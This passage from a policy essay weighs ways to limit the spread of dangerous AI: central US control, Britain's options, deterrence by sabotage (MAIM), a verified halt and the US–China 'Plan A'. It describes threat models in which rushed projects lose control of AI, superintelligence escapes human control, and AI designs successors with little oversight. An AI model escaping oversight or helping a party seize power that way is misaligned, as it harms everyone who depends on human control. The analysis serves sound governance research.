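Hardware checks alone would not detect research into better algorithms, which could gradually make the limits ineffective. The same research would weaken a licence that applies only above a certain amount of compute.

Graded access would control what people do with a finished model. Anyone could use a version that refuses dangerous requests, while a hospital or security company could prove its identity and get access to more capabilities. Anthropic did something like this privately when it gave Mythos Preview to selected partners. Graded access would stop much casual misuse and leave a record of who asked for what. It would not catch a trusted customer who turned malicious, a criminal with a stolen account, or someone who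 split a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions, and it is useless once the weights are public.

Finally, a government would have to stop people who ignored the rules. At home it could use the police and courts. Abroad it might need sanctions, sabotage or force, and Choussat cites the bombing of Iranian enrichment facilities as an example from nuclear non-proliferation. Choussat and Khoja suggest that a state could cut off key suppliers, corrupt a rival's training data, or attack its chips with a computer worm like Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian centrifuges. Such attacks could delay only projects that inspectors had found, and the target might retaliate.

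Central control requires dominance only when an unwilling country has to be forced to comply. Any government can secure model weights and license training on its own territory, and several governments can agree to do so together.

### The US National Project

The institute's research agenda describes the fullest form of central control in a scenario called the "US National Project", which draws on the ideas of Aschenbrenner and Amodei. The government would first help AI companies with security and restrict exports. It would then take charge of frontier development, perhaps by nationalising the companies, backing one of them, or partnering with them. It would absorb friendly projects at home and abroad and block the rest. From there it would follow the dominance doctrine, racing to superintelligence so it could shut down every competing project and perhaps force other countries into an American-led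 system.

The agenda compares a single project to the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, which each cost about half a percent of American GDP in their peak years. Such a project would end the race between American companies, which a lead over China would not do. It would also make a pause easier to arrange, since fewer developers would have to agree.

The institute's team rates the project against three alternatives. In a global halt, countries jointly build the means to stop frontier AI and eventually use them. Under a light-touch approach, private companies carry on much as they do now. In the sabotage scenario, countries hold each other back by threatening to attack rival AI projects.

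| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The National Project does well only against misuse, and the team rejects it as extremely dangerous. China might overtake the project, terrorists might obtain its technology anyway, Russia might threaten nuclear war, or a chip shortage might stall AI progress. A rushed project might lose control of its own AI. Even a superintelligence might fail to overcome nuclear deterrence, and if it succeeded, officials might use it to seize power at home.

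These ratings are the judgements of a team that believes near-term superintelligence would escape human control by default. A more optimistic reader would lower the project's first rating but keep the high ratings for war and lock-in, because other countries could fear an obedient superintelligence just as much.

Much of the added danger comes from racing to build superintelligence. According to the agenda, export controls and secure weights would also help countries that wanted a joint halt, so a government could adopt most of the access restrictions without joining the race. It would then have to persuade other countries rather than hope to overwhelm them.

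### Whether the argument favours one country

Choussat thinks the American and Chinese governments will each take over their leading laboratories, so that no single country holds this power. He thinks the two may then work together to keep everyone else from building comparable AI. He and Khoja have since proposed that each country let the other's inspectors into its laboratories to read company messages, code and records of computer use. Choussat also thinks most people might live well under such a monopoly, though that would not show that the world needs one.

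For stopping terrorists, the lead that the United States and China have over everyone else matters far more than whether the United States is two years or two weeks ahead of China. Bostrom's theory does not favour control by a single country either. He writes that one superpower dominant enough to impose a solution in an emergency would "theoretically" be satisfactory, but he says the same of any global authority that can impose one.

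Choussat's own reasoning casts doubt on whether one country could impose central control. He writes that the United States, despite its vast military superiority, cannot impose its wishes on North Korea because North Korea could do too much damage with nuclear weapons. China has far more nuclear weapons and a large AI industry. If attack really has the advantage over defense, China could threaten terrible harm to any country that tried to shut down Chinese laboratories. Choussat argues elsewhere that nuclear weapons will only temporarily protect a country that lacks comparable AI, but China is probably too close behind for this to apply.

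An attempt at sole control could also create the first-strike incentive that Aschenbrenner acknowledges. In Bostrom's terms, it might remove a Type 1 vulnerability but add a Type 2a one. Bostrom names AI among the technologies that could one day reward whoever strikes first.

Acting alone is faster. Bostrom observes that holdouts and domestic opposition can delay international agreements for decades. If a dangerous capability appeared suddenly, one powerful government might be the only authority ready to respond. But the best open-weight models are Chinese, so American controls would leave one of the main routes of proliferation open if China ignored them.

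### Whether controlling a few capabilities would be enough

Restricting only the most dangerous capabilities would do far less harm than restricting all strong AI. Bostrom's argument supports only the narrower restriction, because it concerns only acts that almost everyone wants to prevent. Choussat also wants ordinary people to have powerful AI, once a central authority has dealt with its dangerous uses. For example, an AI doing research could invent medicines under monitoring that prevented it from designing bioweapons. But he expects some restrictions in robotics, AI research, biology, engineering and materials science, which cover more than "a few capabilities".

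Useful skills are also hard to separate from dangerous ones. In *AI and Cheap Weapons*, Choussat argues that the skills that make a model economically valuable often carry over to weapons. Finding flaws in software is one example.

To prevent biological attacks, governments can control materials as well as AI. Bostrom suggests that countries could have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy a DNA synthesis machine. They could also check the backgrounds of people who work in certain laboratories. An attacker with expert advice from an AI would still have to get past these companies. Hacking has no comparable physical stage, so governments would have to control the models and their users, or fix vulnerable software before it is attacked.

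Selective control is more realistic for paid services than for open models, whose users can remove any restrictions. A government therefore has to allow or block the release of an open model as a whole.

Narrow rules also require closer inspection of laboratories than broad bans do. Choussat and Khoja would let developers keep improving AI in approved areas, such as medicine and software with mathematically proven properties, while limiting progress elsewhere. Inspectors would have to study training data and experiment logs to enforce this, whereas they might only have to look at the cables between the chips to enforce a ban on all large training runs.

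## What Britain could lead, and what it depends on others for

No serious proposal calls for Britain to dominate AI. British politicians and researchers have asked for leadership, influence and reliable access to other countries' models, but none has explained how Britain could get far enough ahead to set terms for the United States or China.

Britain comes up in this argument partly because DeepMind, one of the leading AI laboratories, is in London. Demis Hassabis and two colleagues founded it there in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014 for £400 million, according to the New Statesman (2026). The British government also runs the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models. British and American intelligence agencies have worked closely together since the Second World War, so the two governments are used to sharing secrets.

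The argument that a smaller democracy would be a safer steward of advanced AI than a superpower better supports giving Britain a say in how others use AI than giving it a commanding lead. The argument has some appeal because Britain could not impose its will on the world today, but with a decisive strategic advantage it would no longer be weak. Its constitution would not offer much protection, because Parliament can pass almost any law by a simple majority and no court can strike down its Acts. And as long as Britain stayed weak, it would struggle to refuse an American demand to hand the technology over.

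### What the British proposals ask for

The most detailed plan is in *A New National Purpose* (2023), a Tony Blair Institute paper by Tony Blair, a former Labour prime minister, and William Hague, a former Conservative leader. They proposed a national laboratory, provisionally called Sentinel, to test the most capable models and work out how to control them. It would also tell governments when superintelligence looked likely within two years, and could help coordinate a slowdown. Sentinel was meant to understand frontier AI, and to advance it only if safety improved too. Allies could join, and within five years it would become the "brain" of an international regulator similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

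Blair and Hague asked for 30,000 AI chips for British researchers, ten times the number then planned and about as many as OpenAI had used to train one model. Anyone who wanted a large share would have to show that they would use it responsibly. Blair and Hague called for democratic control mainly because they feared that private companies could become more powerful than governments. They recommended that Britain broadly follow American standards at first, and did not aim to overtake the United States.

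James Phillips, who helped write the plan, had been an adviser in Downing Street. In *Mind games* (2023), he recalls hearing in that job that researchers at AI companies believed superintelligence was much closer than anyone was saying publicly, and that some were frightened of what they were building.

Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor, made a more drastic proposal in the *Financial Times* in April 2023. *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (Hogarth, 2023) describes "the Island", a heavily guarded facility with no connection to outside networks. Experts could try to build superintelligence there, and every other attempt would be illegal. The experts could sell a system outside only once it was provably safe. This is a strong form of central control, but not by Britain, since Hogarth's model was CERN, the particle physics laboratory that many governments run together. Two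 months later, the British government put him in charge of its new £100 million AI taskforce, which grew into AISI and tests models that others build.

The government calls its programme "sovereign AI". In a letter to Parliament, the Technology Secretary, Liz Kendall (2025), defined sovereign capability as having what Britain needs "to become a global leader in AI", and hoped to create "national AI champions". The UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* (June 2026) and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced more money.

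| Announced | Public money | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Up to £500 million | A fund that invests in British AI start-ups |
| June 2026 | £750 million | An AI supercomputer due in 2030, including £400 million for chips |
| October 2026 | £165 million | Protection against biological threats, including a new AI laboratory |
| October 2026 | £120 million | More testing and research at AISI |
| October 2026 | £60 million | An addition to the start-up fund |

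Kendall called AI hardware "a race Britain can win", which is the closest the government comes to talking about dominance. She was referring to chip sales, and hoped for 5% of the world market. By October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was arguing only that Britain "cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas".

### Building a rival frontier project

To lead in its own right, Britain would need a developer that could compete with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and it is far from having the compute for one. Companies backed by the Sovereign AI Fund can get up to one million GPU hours (a GPU hour is one AI chip running for one hour). That would run 10,000 chips, the low end of Barnett's estimate for training a frontier model, for about four days, while frontier training runs last for weeks or months.

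Demand from British companies is much higher than that. Sovereign AI Fund's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reports more than 200 applications in three months, for a total of over 67 million hours of chip time. But granting every request would have occupied 100,000 chips for only four weeks. The new supercomputer will not arrive until 2030, two years after Anthropic's scenarios are set. £150 million of its chip budget is for chips that run finished models.

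The British start-up Cosine still plans to train a "frontier" model, Lumen Sovereign, on Isambard-AI, a government-funded supercomputer in Bristol, and has signed up BT, HSBC and BAE, according to *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model* (Constantin, 2026). A bank or an arms manufacturer might well want a model that no foreign government can switch off, even if it is worse than the best American ones, as it probably will be with so little compute.

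Britain is just as short of money. Blair and Hague put DeepMind's budget at about £1 billion a year before it merged with Google's other AI researchers, so the start-up fund's original £500 million would have covered about six months of it. The fund spreads that money across many companies, usually investing £1 million to £10 million in each. Blair and Hague had warned that it was better to fund nothing than to fund a laboratory too small to matter globally.

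Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) estimates that Britain hosts about 4% of the world's AI compute but has sovereign control over only about 0.1%. Foreign cloud companies own most of the rest and manage it through their own software. If those companies or their governments withdrew access, the servers in Britain could become useless.

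The British government could regulate DeepMind's London offices, or in an extreme case try to nationalise them, but it would not gain Google's chips, most of which are abroad, and many of the researchers could move to California. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has supported an American body to set AI standards, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*.

The Oxford researchers doubt that any middle power can reach the frontier alone. They suggest that Britain form a consortium, like CERN or Airbus, with countries such as Canada, France, Japan and South Korea. Together these countries have far more money and talent than Britain alone. Airbus shows that a group of countries can catch up with a dominant American company, but it was founded in 1970 and did not deliver more airliners than Boeing until 2003.

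Even a successful British or multinational project would do little to slow proliferation, because it would add another source of dangerous models. It would give its members independence, a separate goal that may be worth the risk to them.

### Guaranteed access as a junior partner

A cheaper option is for Britain to let the Americans build the models and get a promise that it can use them. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, think Britain's specialised companies could give the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, something to offer the United States and China in return for their AI. They mention Fractile and Olix, two young AI hardware companies, and Britain's strength in AI for scientific research.

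Britain could also offer sites for data centres. Anton Leicht, who studies AI policy, told 80,000 Hours that American companies would like to spread their computing across more countries, partly because data centres are unpopular at home. A country that could build a gigawatt of capacity in one to two years would have a good case for "access parity", the same access to new models as American customers.

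Britain is badly placed to make that offer. The government admits that some data centre projects face a 15-year wait to connect to the electricity grid. Cavanaugh and Singer add that industrial electricity costs three times as much as in America. Until that changes, Leicht's bargain is more realistic for countries with spare power.

A company could also keep its promise only as long as its own government allowed it to. In June 2026, Washington temporarily stopped foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, and British firms that had started building on one of them lost access overnight. The University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* concluded from this that if you rent AI from abroad, "someone else holds the off switch". For a real guarantee, Britain would need an agreement with the American government, and even that might not last. The United States ended nuclear cooperation with Britain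 in 1946 despite their wartime partnership. In July 2026, a parliamentary committee warned that Britain might not be able to count even on its allies for technology.

Britain's dependence on others is growing. ai@cam's *Refreshing the UK's strategic approach to AI*, a Cambridge University policy brief, asks whether £2 billion of British investment adds up to sovereignty or to "managed dependence". When public services adopt AI, they tend to buy from established technology companies, leaving British start-ups without the large customers they need to grow. The October package has the same problem, because it gives the new biosecurity laboratory £100 million of public money while OpenAI and Anthropic supply up to £200 million in credits for using their models.

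But junior partnership would help slow proliferation, because Britain would use models through a paid service and no new country would get the weights.

### Testing models and brokering agreements

Britain has come closest to leading in testing. AISI was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models in the spring of 2026. Within a week, it warned in a published evaluation that Mythos could break into critical infrastructure that had previously been secure. Mythos was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

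Early access is valuable because a developer can still change its safeguards before release. In 2025, Anthropic let government researchers examine models at several stages of development, including versions not available to the public. It also gave them information about its safeguards while they tried to get round them. Their findings led Anthropic to change its defences, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Testing after release can still find problems, but customers may already have found them.

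AISI cannot make a company cooperate. Before Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, it gave access to comparable American organisations but not to AISI. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic did not publicly explain the decision, and British officials feared that American companies were becoming protectionist.

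The government pointed out that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only a week earlier. But later in September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that both companies might keep their next models from the institute. The exclusion does not seem to have been permanent, since in December AISI published results from a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. AISI has access only when the companies choose to give it, which is a weak basis for a national strategy.

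In The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, which published the 2023 plan, says any British strategy that relies on AISI for more than two years "is unserious". He thinks Washington increasingly treats its AI lead as a security asset and could see foreign safety institutes as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called Anthropic's decision to skip the tests a "worrying precedent" and considers AISI more capable overall than its American counterpart. If he is right, the United States also loses something when AISI is shut out.

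Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argues that an institute that depends on voluntary testing "has no teeth" and that governments should make testing compulsory. Britain could do so for models sold there, but a company that objected could release its model everywhere else first. The law would therefore protect British users more than it slowed the spread of AI. Blair and Hague had a better idea, which was for several governments to refuse to buy powerful models that Sentinel had not tested.

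Britain's AI Security Institute needs nobody's permission to test open-weight models. It found that two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Measuring this gap helps governments judge how long they have to prepare before open-weight models match closed ones.

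Britain has also had some success as a broker. It held the first global AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, and both the United States and China signed the declaration. AISI later brought together more than 100 experts to write the *International AI Safety Report*, with advice from a panel nominated by over 30 governments. A country can do this work without much compute or a frontier company of its own. Britain would find it harder to check whether the two powers were keeping an agreement, because China has little reason to see one of Washington's closest intelligence allies as neutral.

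## Proposals to limit the spread without one dominant state

Several proposals, including an agreement between the United States and China, aim to slow the spread of dangerous AI without putting a single country in charge. Their supporters agree that proliferation is dangerous and delay is valuable, but they reject the fourth premise of the argument for dominance, that only a state with a large lead can impose that delay. They disagree with each other about who should hold power instead and what would stop cheating.

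| Proposal | Who holds power | What stops cheating | Does it need an American lead to begin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats of sabotage | The United States and China, each over its own AI industry | Spying, and attacks on projects that go too far | No |
| A joint project of democracies | A coalition, with fixed shares of the vote | Members watch one another, but outsiders can still race | Yes, or at least a lead for the coalition |
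| A verified halt | The governments that sign | Chip tracking, inspections and bans on some research | No |
| An international compute body | The body and its members, each able to stop the work | Most frontier chips sit in a few shared sites | No |
| Plan A, a shared slowdown | The United States and China, with other countries in lesser roles | Inspected data centres, and the power to destroy each other's new chips | No, but the lead gives China a reason to sign |

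### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known proposal of this kind is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI. They argue that if one great power tried to build superintelligence, other states would try to sabotage the project before it was finished, because the winner might be able to neutralize everyone else's nuclear weapons. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

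Under MAIM, each government spies on the other's laboratories. If a project looks like a bid for dominance, the rival starts with covert interference, such as spoiling a training run. If that fails, it escalates to open cyberattacks, then missile strikes on data centres or their power plants, and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. The government under attack can back down at any stage. Ideally, the threat alone deters both sides from seeking dominance.

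Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that frontier AI is easy to sabotage. The data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. These weaknesses are also why they reject a government project to gain a monopoly. Rivals would notice it early and treat it as close to an act of war. A government in a hurry would also be tempted to let AI systems design their successors with little human oversight, and could lose control of the resulting systems.

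Terrorists and rogue states require a different approach, because deterrence does not work on a group that does not fear retaliation. The United States and China would each run controls in its own bloc. They would treat advanced chips somewhat like nuclear bomb material, tracking each one from the factory to the data centre and breaking up smuggling networks. Companies would guard their model weights and screen requests for dangerous help. The two powers could do this while remaining rivals, since neither wants a terrorist group to have a new pathogen.

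This approach addresses the fear of misuse more directly than an American lead over China would, but it depends on Beijing stopping Chinese companies from publishing the weights of dangerous models. If Beijing refused, sabotage would not help much, because nobody can recall published weights.

The two halves of the plan also conflict. As *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out, laboratories would need security strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for a rival government to see what they are doing and interfere. That may be possible today, when a good intelligence service can do far more than a criminal gang. It will be harder if AI gives gangs some of the same skills.

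#### Why nuclear deterrence is a poor comparison

*Superintelligence Strategy* invites the comparison with nuclear weapons, but the two kinds of deterrence work differently. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) sets out the difference in a simple model. In a nuclear standoff, a first strike breaks even when the value of winning, V, satisfies

V = (I + (1 − p) × D) / p

Here p is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before they can be used in reply, D is the damage from retaliation, and I is the cost of the attack. If I is 1, D is 100 and p is 0.5, an attack is worthwhile only if winning is worth at least 102. If p falls to 0.1, winning has to be worth at least 910. Very destructive weapons that can survive a first strike therefore make an attack less attractive.

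In the model's AI race, a country that waits gains no safety, because its rival carries on and may cause the same disaster. The size of the disaster therefore doesn't affect the country's decision, even if it expects a catastrophe. This result depends on the rival carrying on regardless. If one country's waiting leads the other to wait too, as under a verified agreement, both are safer.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence. It relies on stopping a project, so it does not need retaliation, and the threat can work even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

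#### Detection and red lines

A government has to know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* describes two possible mistakes: missing an advance that lets a rival achieve dominance, and attacking because ordinary research looks like a threat. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) explains why both are likely. A model trained to write better software may also become better at AI research without anyone intending it. Developers often cannot predict what their own models will be able to do, and a foreign spy would find it even harder. New tools can also make a model more capable after training ends.

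Hendrycks and Khoja answer that governments could inspect data centres and check the location of chips. MIRI considers this argument circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to make a rival accept inspections, but without inspections nobody can tell when to carry out the threat. A government could avoid this problem by threatening targets that are easier to see, including ones with no clear connection to dangerous AI, but that looks more like blackmail than self-defence.

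Even with perfect information, states would still have to decide what deserves a response. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, since a nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else. Hendrycks's example of a red line for AI is a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing AI research entirely on their own. But a laboratory could approach that line gradually, handing over a little more of the work each month, so that rivals never had an obvious moment to object. Some critics also fear that superintelligence might be only days or weeks away once research was fully automated.

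Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections that last step takes months to years, and that deterrence can work without precise red lines. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no one has taken down the American power grid. This is a reasonable defence of ambiguity, but a country at least knows whether it has caused a nationwide blackout, and the gradual automation of research has no equivalent event.

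#### Whether sabotage would work, and where it could lead

Sabotage might only delay a determined country. According to MIRI, even the Stuxnet worm probably affected just 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. A developer whose training run is spoiled can go back to an earlier copy of the model. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the two countries often sabotaged each other and both continued more slowly.

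In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that a country that gives up its AI project loses roughly what it would lose if a rival destroyed it, so it may as well carry on and hope. To deter that country, the rival would have to threaten something worse than the loss of the project, which makes war more likely. The researchers also fear that faulty intelligence could prompt a premature attack.

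Hendrycks and Khoja argue that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. Without agreed steps and regular talks, they say, frightened governments might go straight to war. They add that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a project, because a country would have to spend money and time protecting its laboratories from attack, and refusing to negotiate would reveal its intentions. Their reply does not answer the critics' strongest point, which is that a government preparing to sabotage its rival gives the rival more reason to hide its work, and secrecy makes mistakes more likely.

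Mueller and Mazarr, who co-wrote the RAND commentary, have also argued for making countries less fragile instead of threatening their projects. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes AI infrastructure that can survive disruption, and Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and reassurance. A country that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to attack. But resilience by itself does little to keep dangerous models away from small groups.

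### A project run by democracies

Other proposals would let one project lead but give several countries control of it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what would happen if the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) became a world government without anyone planning it.

If developers can make AI follow instructions reliably, the argument goes, someone has to decide whose instructions it follows, and the obvious choice is the project's governing board. If AGI then leads quickly to superintelligence, the board gains a decisive strategic advantage. It might automate almost the whole economy, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop them from building comparable AI. Nobody could then force the board to give power back, though it could still choose to.

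How likely a project is to become a world government depends on how quickly AI improves, how long the improvement lasts, and whether the project needs outside help. A private company is the least likely to become one, because its own government could see what was happening and take it over. A government project has no such authority above it, although other countries could threaten war or withhold parts for making chips. A coalition that contained the whole chip supply chain would have even less to fear from outsiders. Such a coalition, which Forethought prefers, is therefore the project most likely to become a world government.

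Forethought wants several governments in the project so that they could restrain one another, including by opposing a member that became authoritarian. The members would be democracies, partly because the United States would probably refuse to share control with the whole world and might go ahead alone if pressed. Forethought also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to join, the figure was 31%.

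Governments would lead the project, because company boards were never designed to exercise political power and a chief executive might ignore the board. The first rules would be temporary. Members would agree to renegotiate them after a set number of years, as the members of the satellite organisation Intelsat did, and by then they could ask advanced AI for help. This is sensible, because nobody knows how to design a good world government today. But members who liked the temporary rules might refuse to change them, and by then no outside court or army could force them to.

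Each country would have a fixed share of the votes. If votes depended on population, a country could gain power by rapidly adding citizens, perhaps even digital ones. If every country had one vote, around 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. Forethought admits that fixed shares could become very unfair as populations changed. For Britain, a guaranteed share would be far more secure than access to American models, because Washington can withdraw that access.

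Countries outside the project would receive major benefits and credible assurances that it would respect their sovereignty. Otherwise, they might steal the model weights, take shortcuts on safety to catch up, or attack. Forethought does not explain in detail how to make these assurances credible. China would have much the same reason to distrust them as the promise of non-interference in Aschenbrenner's plan.

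Forethought says it holds these conclusions weakly and that the note is closer to work in progress than its usual publications. It argues only that the possibility of an accidental world government makes each feature more desirable. It does not claim that governments should build such a project, all things considered.

A joint project would reduce the number of companies that could leak or publish a dangerous model. But it works only if the coalition gets to AGI first, which for now means relying on the lead of American companies. The members would therefore share the control that one dominant state would otherwise hold, but they would still be racing China. Amodei's coalition is looser, since its members would keep their AI projects separate.

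### A verified halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute would rather stop the AI race than choose a country to win it. Its technical governance team distinguishes an "Off Switch", the equipment, laws and institutions that would let governments halt dangerous AI development whenever they chose, from a "Halt", a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI. The moratorium would last until researchers could justify confidence that work could resume without catastrophe. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* warns that this might take decades.

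Governments that see no need for a halt might still want the switch, because the records and inspections it requires would also help them find terrorists' AI projects or limit a dangerous capability that appeared suddenly. They could build the switch together before agreeing on when to use it.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an agreement that would stop dangerous advances but let people keep using current AI systems that are safe. The agreement would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. This ban is meant to keep better algorithms from undermining the agreement's limits on chips. However, a few people working on an algorithm would be much harder for inspectors to detect than a data centre full of chips.

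In the July 2026 version of the agreement, Scher and colleagues say it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but that advances in AI could make it less effective. They acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

A halt would need enforcement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, wrote in 2023 that countries in such an agreement should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. This resembles MAIM, but the red lines would come much earlier. MIRI suggests placing them at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of chips in data centres, which are easier to see than a model's abilities. An attack might still start a war, but governments would have more warning and less doubt about whether someone had broken the rules.

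A halt to AI development could begin without any country being ahead. If it worked, whichever country was ahead when it began might stay ahead for decades, which could make the countries behind reluctant to sign. A halt would do nothing about open-weight models people had already downloaded.

#### Putting the chips in shared hands

Inspections have missed large secret programmes before. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons and then ran a weapons network of about 40,000 people. Western intelligence underestimated its size about tenfold until defectors revealed it. An automated AI project would have far fewer people who could defect.

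One proposal, from 2026, is for an international organisation to hold most of the world's frontier compute in a few secure facilities. Countries would develop advanced AI there under limits that they could adjust over time. At first, the organisation would make decisions much as the European Coal and Steel Community did, which put the coal and steel industries of France, West Germany and four other countries under a common authority in the 1950s.

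The organisation could withhold chips or models from anyone who broke the rules. Each member could also monitor the work and help stop it, through shared off-switches or, in an extreme case, by intervening alone. The members' powers are meant to prevent the organisation from becoming tyrannical, but they also let members pressure one another, since a government could threaten to interrupt everyone's work over an unrelated dispute.

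France, Britain, the European Union or any other willing group could start the organisation without American leadership and invite others to join. But they control so few of the chips that they could do little more than prepare the rules until the United States and China took part.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, thinks the United States and China should keep developing AI, but slowly and in view of each other. Its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes an imagined future, called "Plan A", in which American and Chinese leaders do this and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project presents Plan A as a recommendation rather than a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the proposal is for development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

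#### How the deal would work

The United States and China would first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. The few companies that design and make the best ones would sell only to licensed customers, with auditors from both countries watching. The two governments would then look for existing chips. Large data centres are hard to hide, and the governments would trace many of the other chips through sales records. The project estimates that they could find 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario.

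The chips would go to "whitesites", data centres that the other country could inspect. Alexander says the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek would keep training models there, but neither country could exceed a shared limit on capability. The two countries would raise the limit together, then pause in the mid-2030s when AI reached the level of the best human experts. For most of the following decade, these expert-level systems would work on alignment while people and other AI systems monitored them.

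Inspections could still break down, and by then both countries would have many more chips than when they signed the deal, so a new race could be over in a month instead of a year. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo describes a remedy he calls "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side could destroy the other's new chips. Each country's chips might need a regular code from the other country to keep working. As a cruder alternative, America could build its new data centres in Mongolia and China could build its in Canada. Seizing or destroying them there would be less likely to start a world war than firing missiles at a site near Washington.

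This is less dangerous than ordinary MAIM because both sides agree on the targets in advance. But each country would have to give its main rival the power to switch off much of its economy, and Canada and Mongolia would have to accept data centres that might become the first targets in a war.

#### What it would do about proliferation

Plan A deliberately helps other countries catch up. Developers would publish how they train their models, including model designs and alignment methods, but customers' conversations would stay private. Publishing this would help outsiders find dangerous practices or hidden loyalties, and would prevent a few companies from controlling all the best AI. It would also show every country how to build models that only a few companies can build today.

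The plan therefore slows the most advanced AI more than it slows proliferation. It would keep model weights secret so that terrorists could not remove the safeguards, and it would invest heavily in defences. Kokotajlo ranks misuse by weak actors last among his five main worries, except where biological weapons are involved. He admits that his answer to such misuse may be the least satisfying part of the plan. Someone who shares Choussat's fear of cheap weapons against which there is no defence would find the plan too permissive.

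One reader of *AI 2040* suggested treating important AI discoveries as secrets, as the US government did with military radar. The reader feared that researchers would publish an algorithm so efficient that dangerous AI could run on modest hardware. The AI Futures Project replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe, but was open to them if there was political will. The plan tries to slow progress in algorithms, and a defender in the same discussion argued that about 90% of that progress depends on large amounts of compute. If that estimate is too high, publishing the research could defeat the chip controls.

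#### Why ten years, and whether anyone would agree

The project also considered a complete and lasting pause, "Plan S", which it said "might even be better" than Plan A. The project's main worry is that a pause would eventually collapse. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* adds that a longer pause gives a secret project more time. Alexander reports that the group calculated a country using the missing 1.5% of its chips would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. That estimate supports a pause of about ten years, but *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges "substantial uncertainty" about covert projects. The timetable would be unsafe if a covert project needed only three years to reach that advantage.

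Getting the United States and China to sign a deal may be harder than catching violations. Friedman observes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the terms most attractive to China, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is least likely to accept. If the deal preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as containment. Kokotajlo thinks the two sides can bargain over this, adding or removing concessions until both are satisfied. In his version, the United States gives up its lead in algorithms but keeps some of its lead in compute.

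China may agree to such a deal once it realises that it will not catch up with the United States, but Kokotajlo thinks its leaders still expect time to favour them. The United States may be even less willing, because a country that is ahead can convince itself that it doesn't need a deal. Export controls could also make a deal harder to verify, because if smugglers have scattered chips around China, Beijing may not know where they are and could not prove that it was complying. Kokotajlo would either enforce the controls properly or repeal them.

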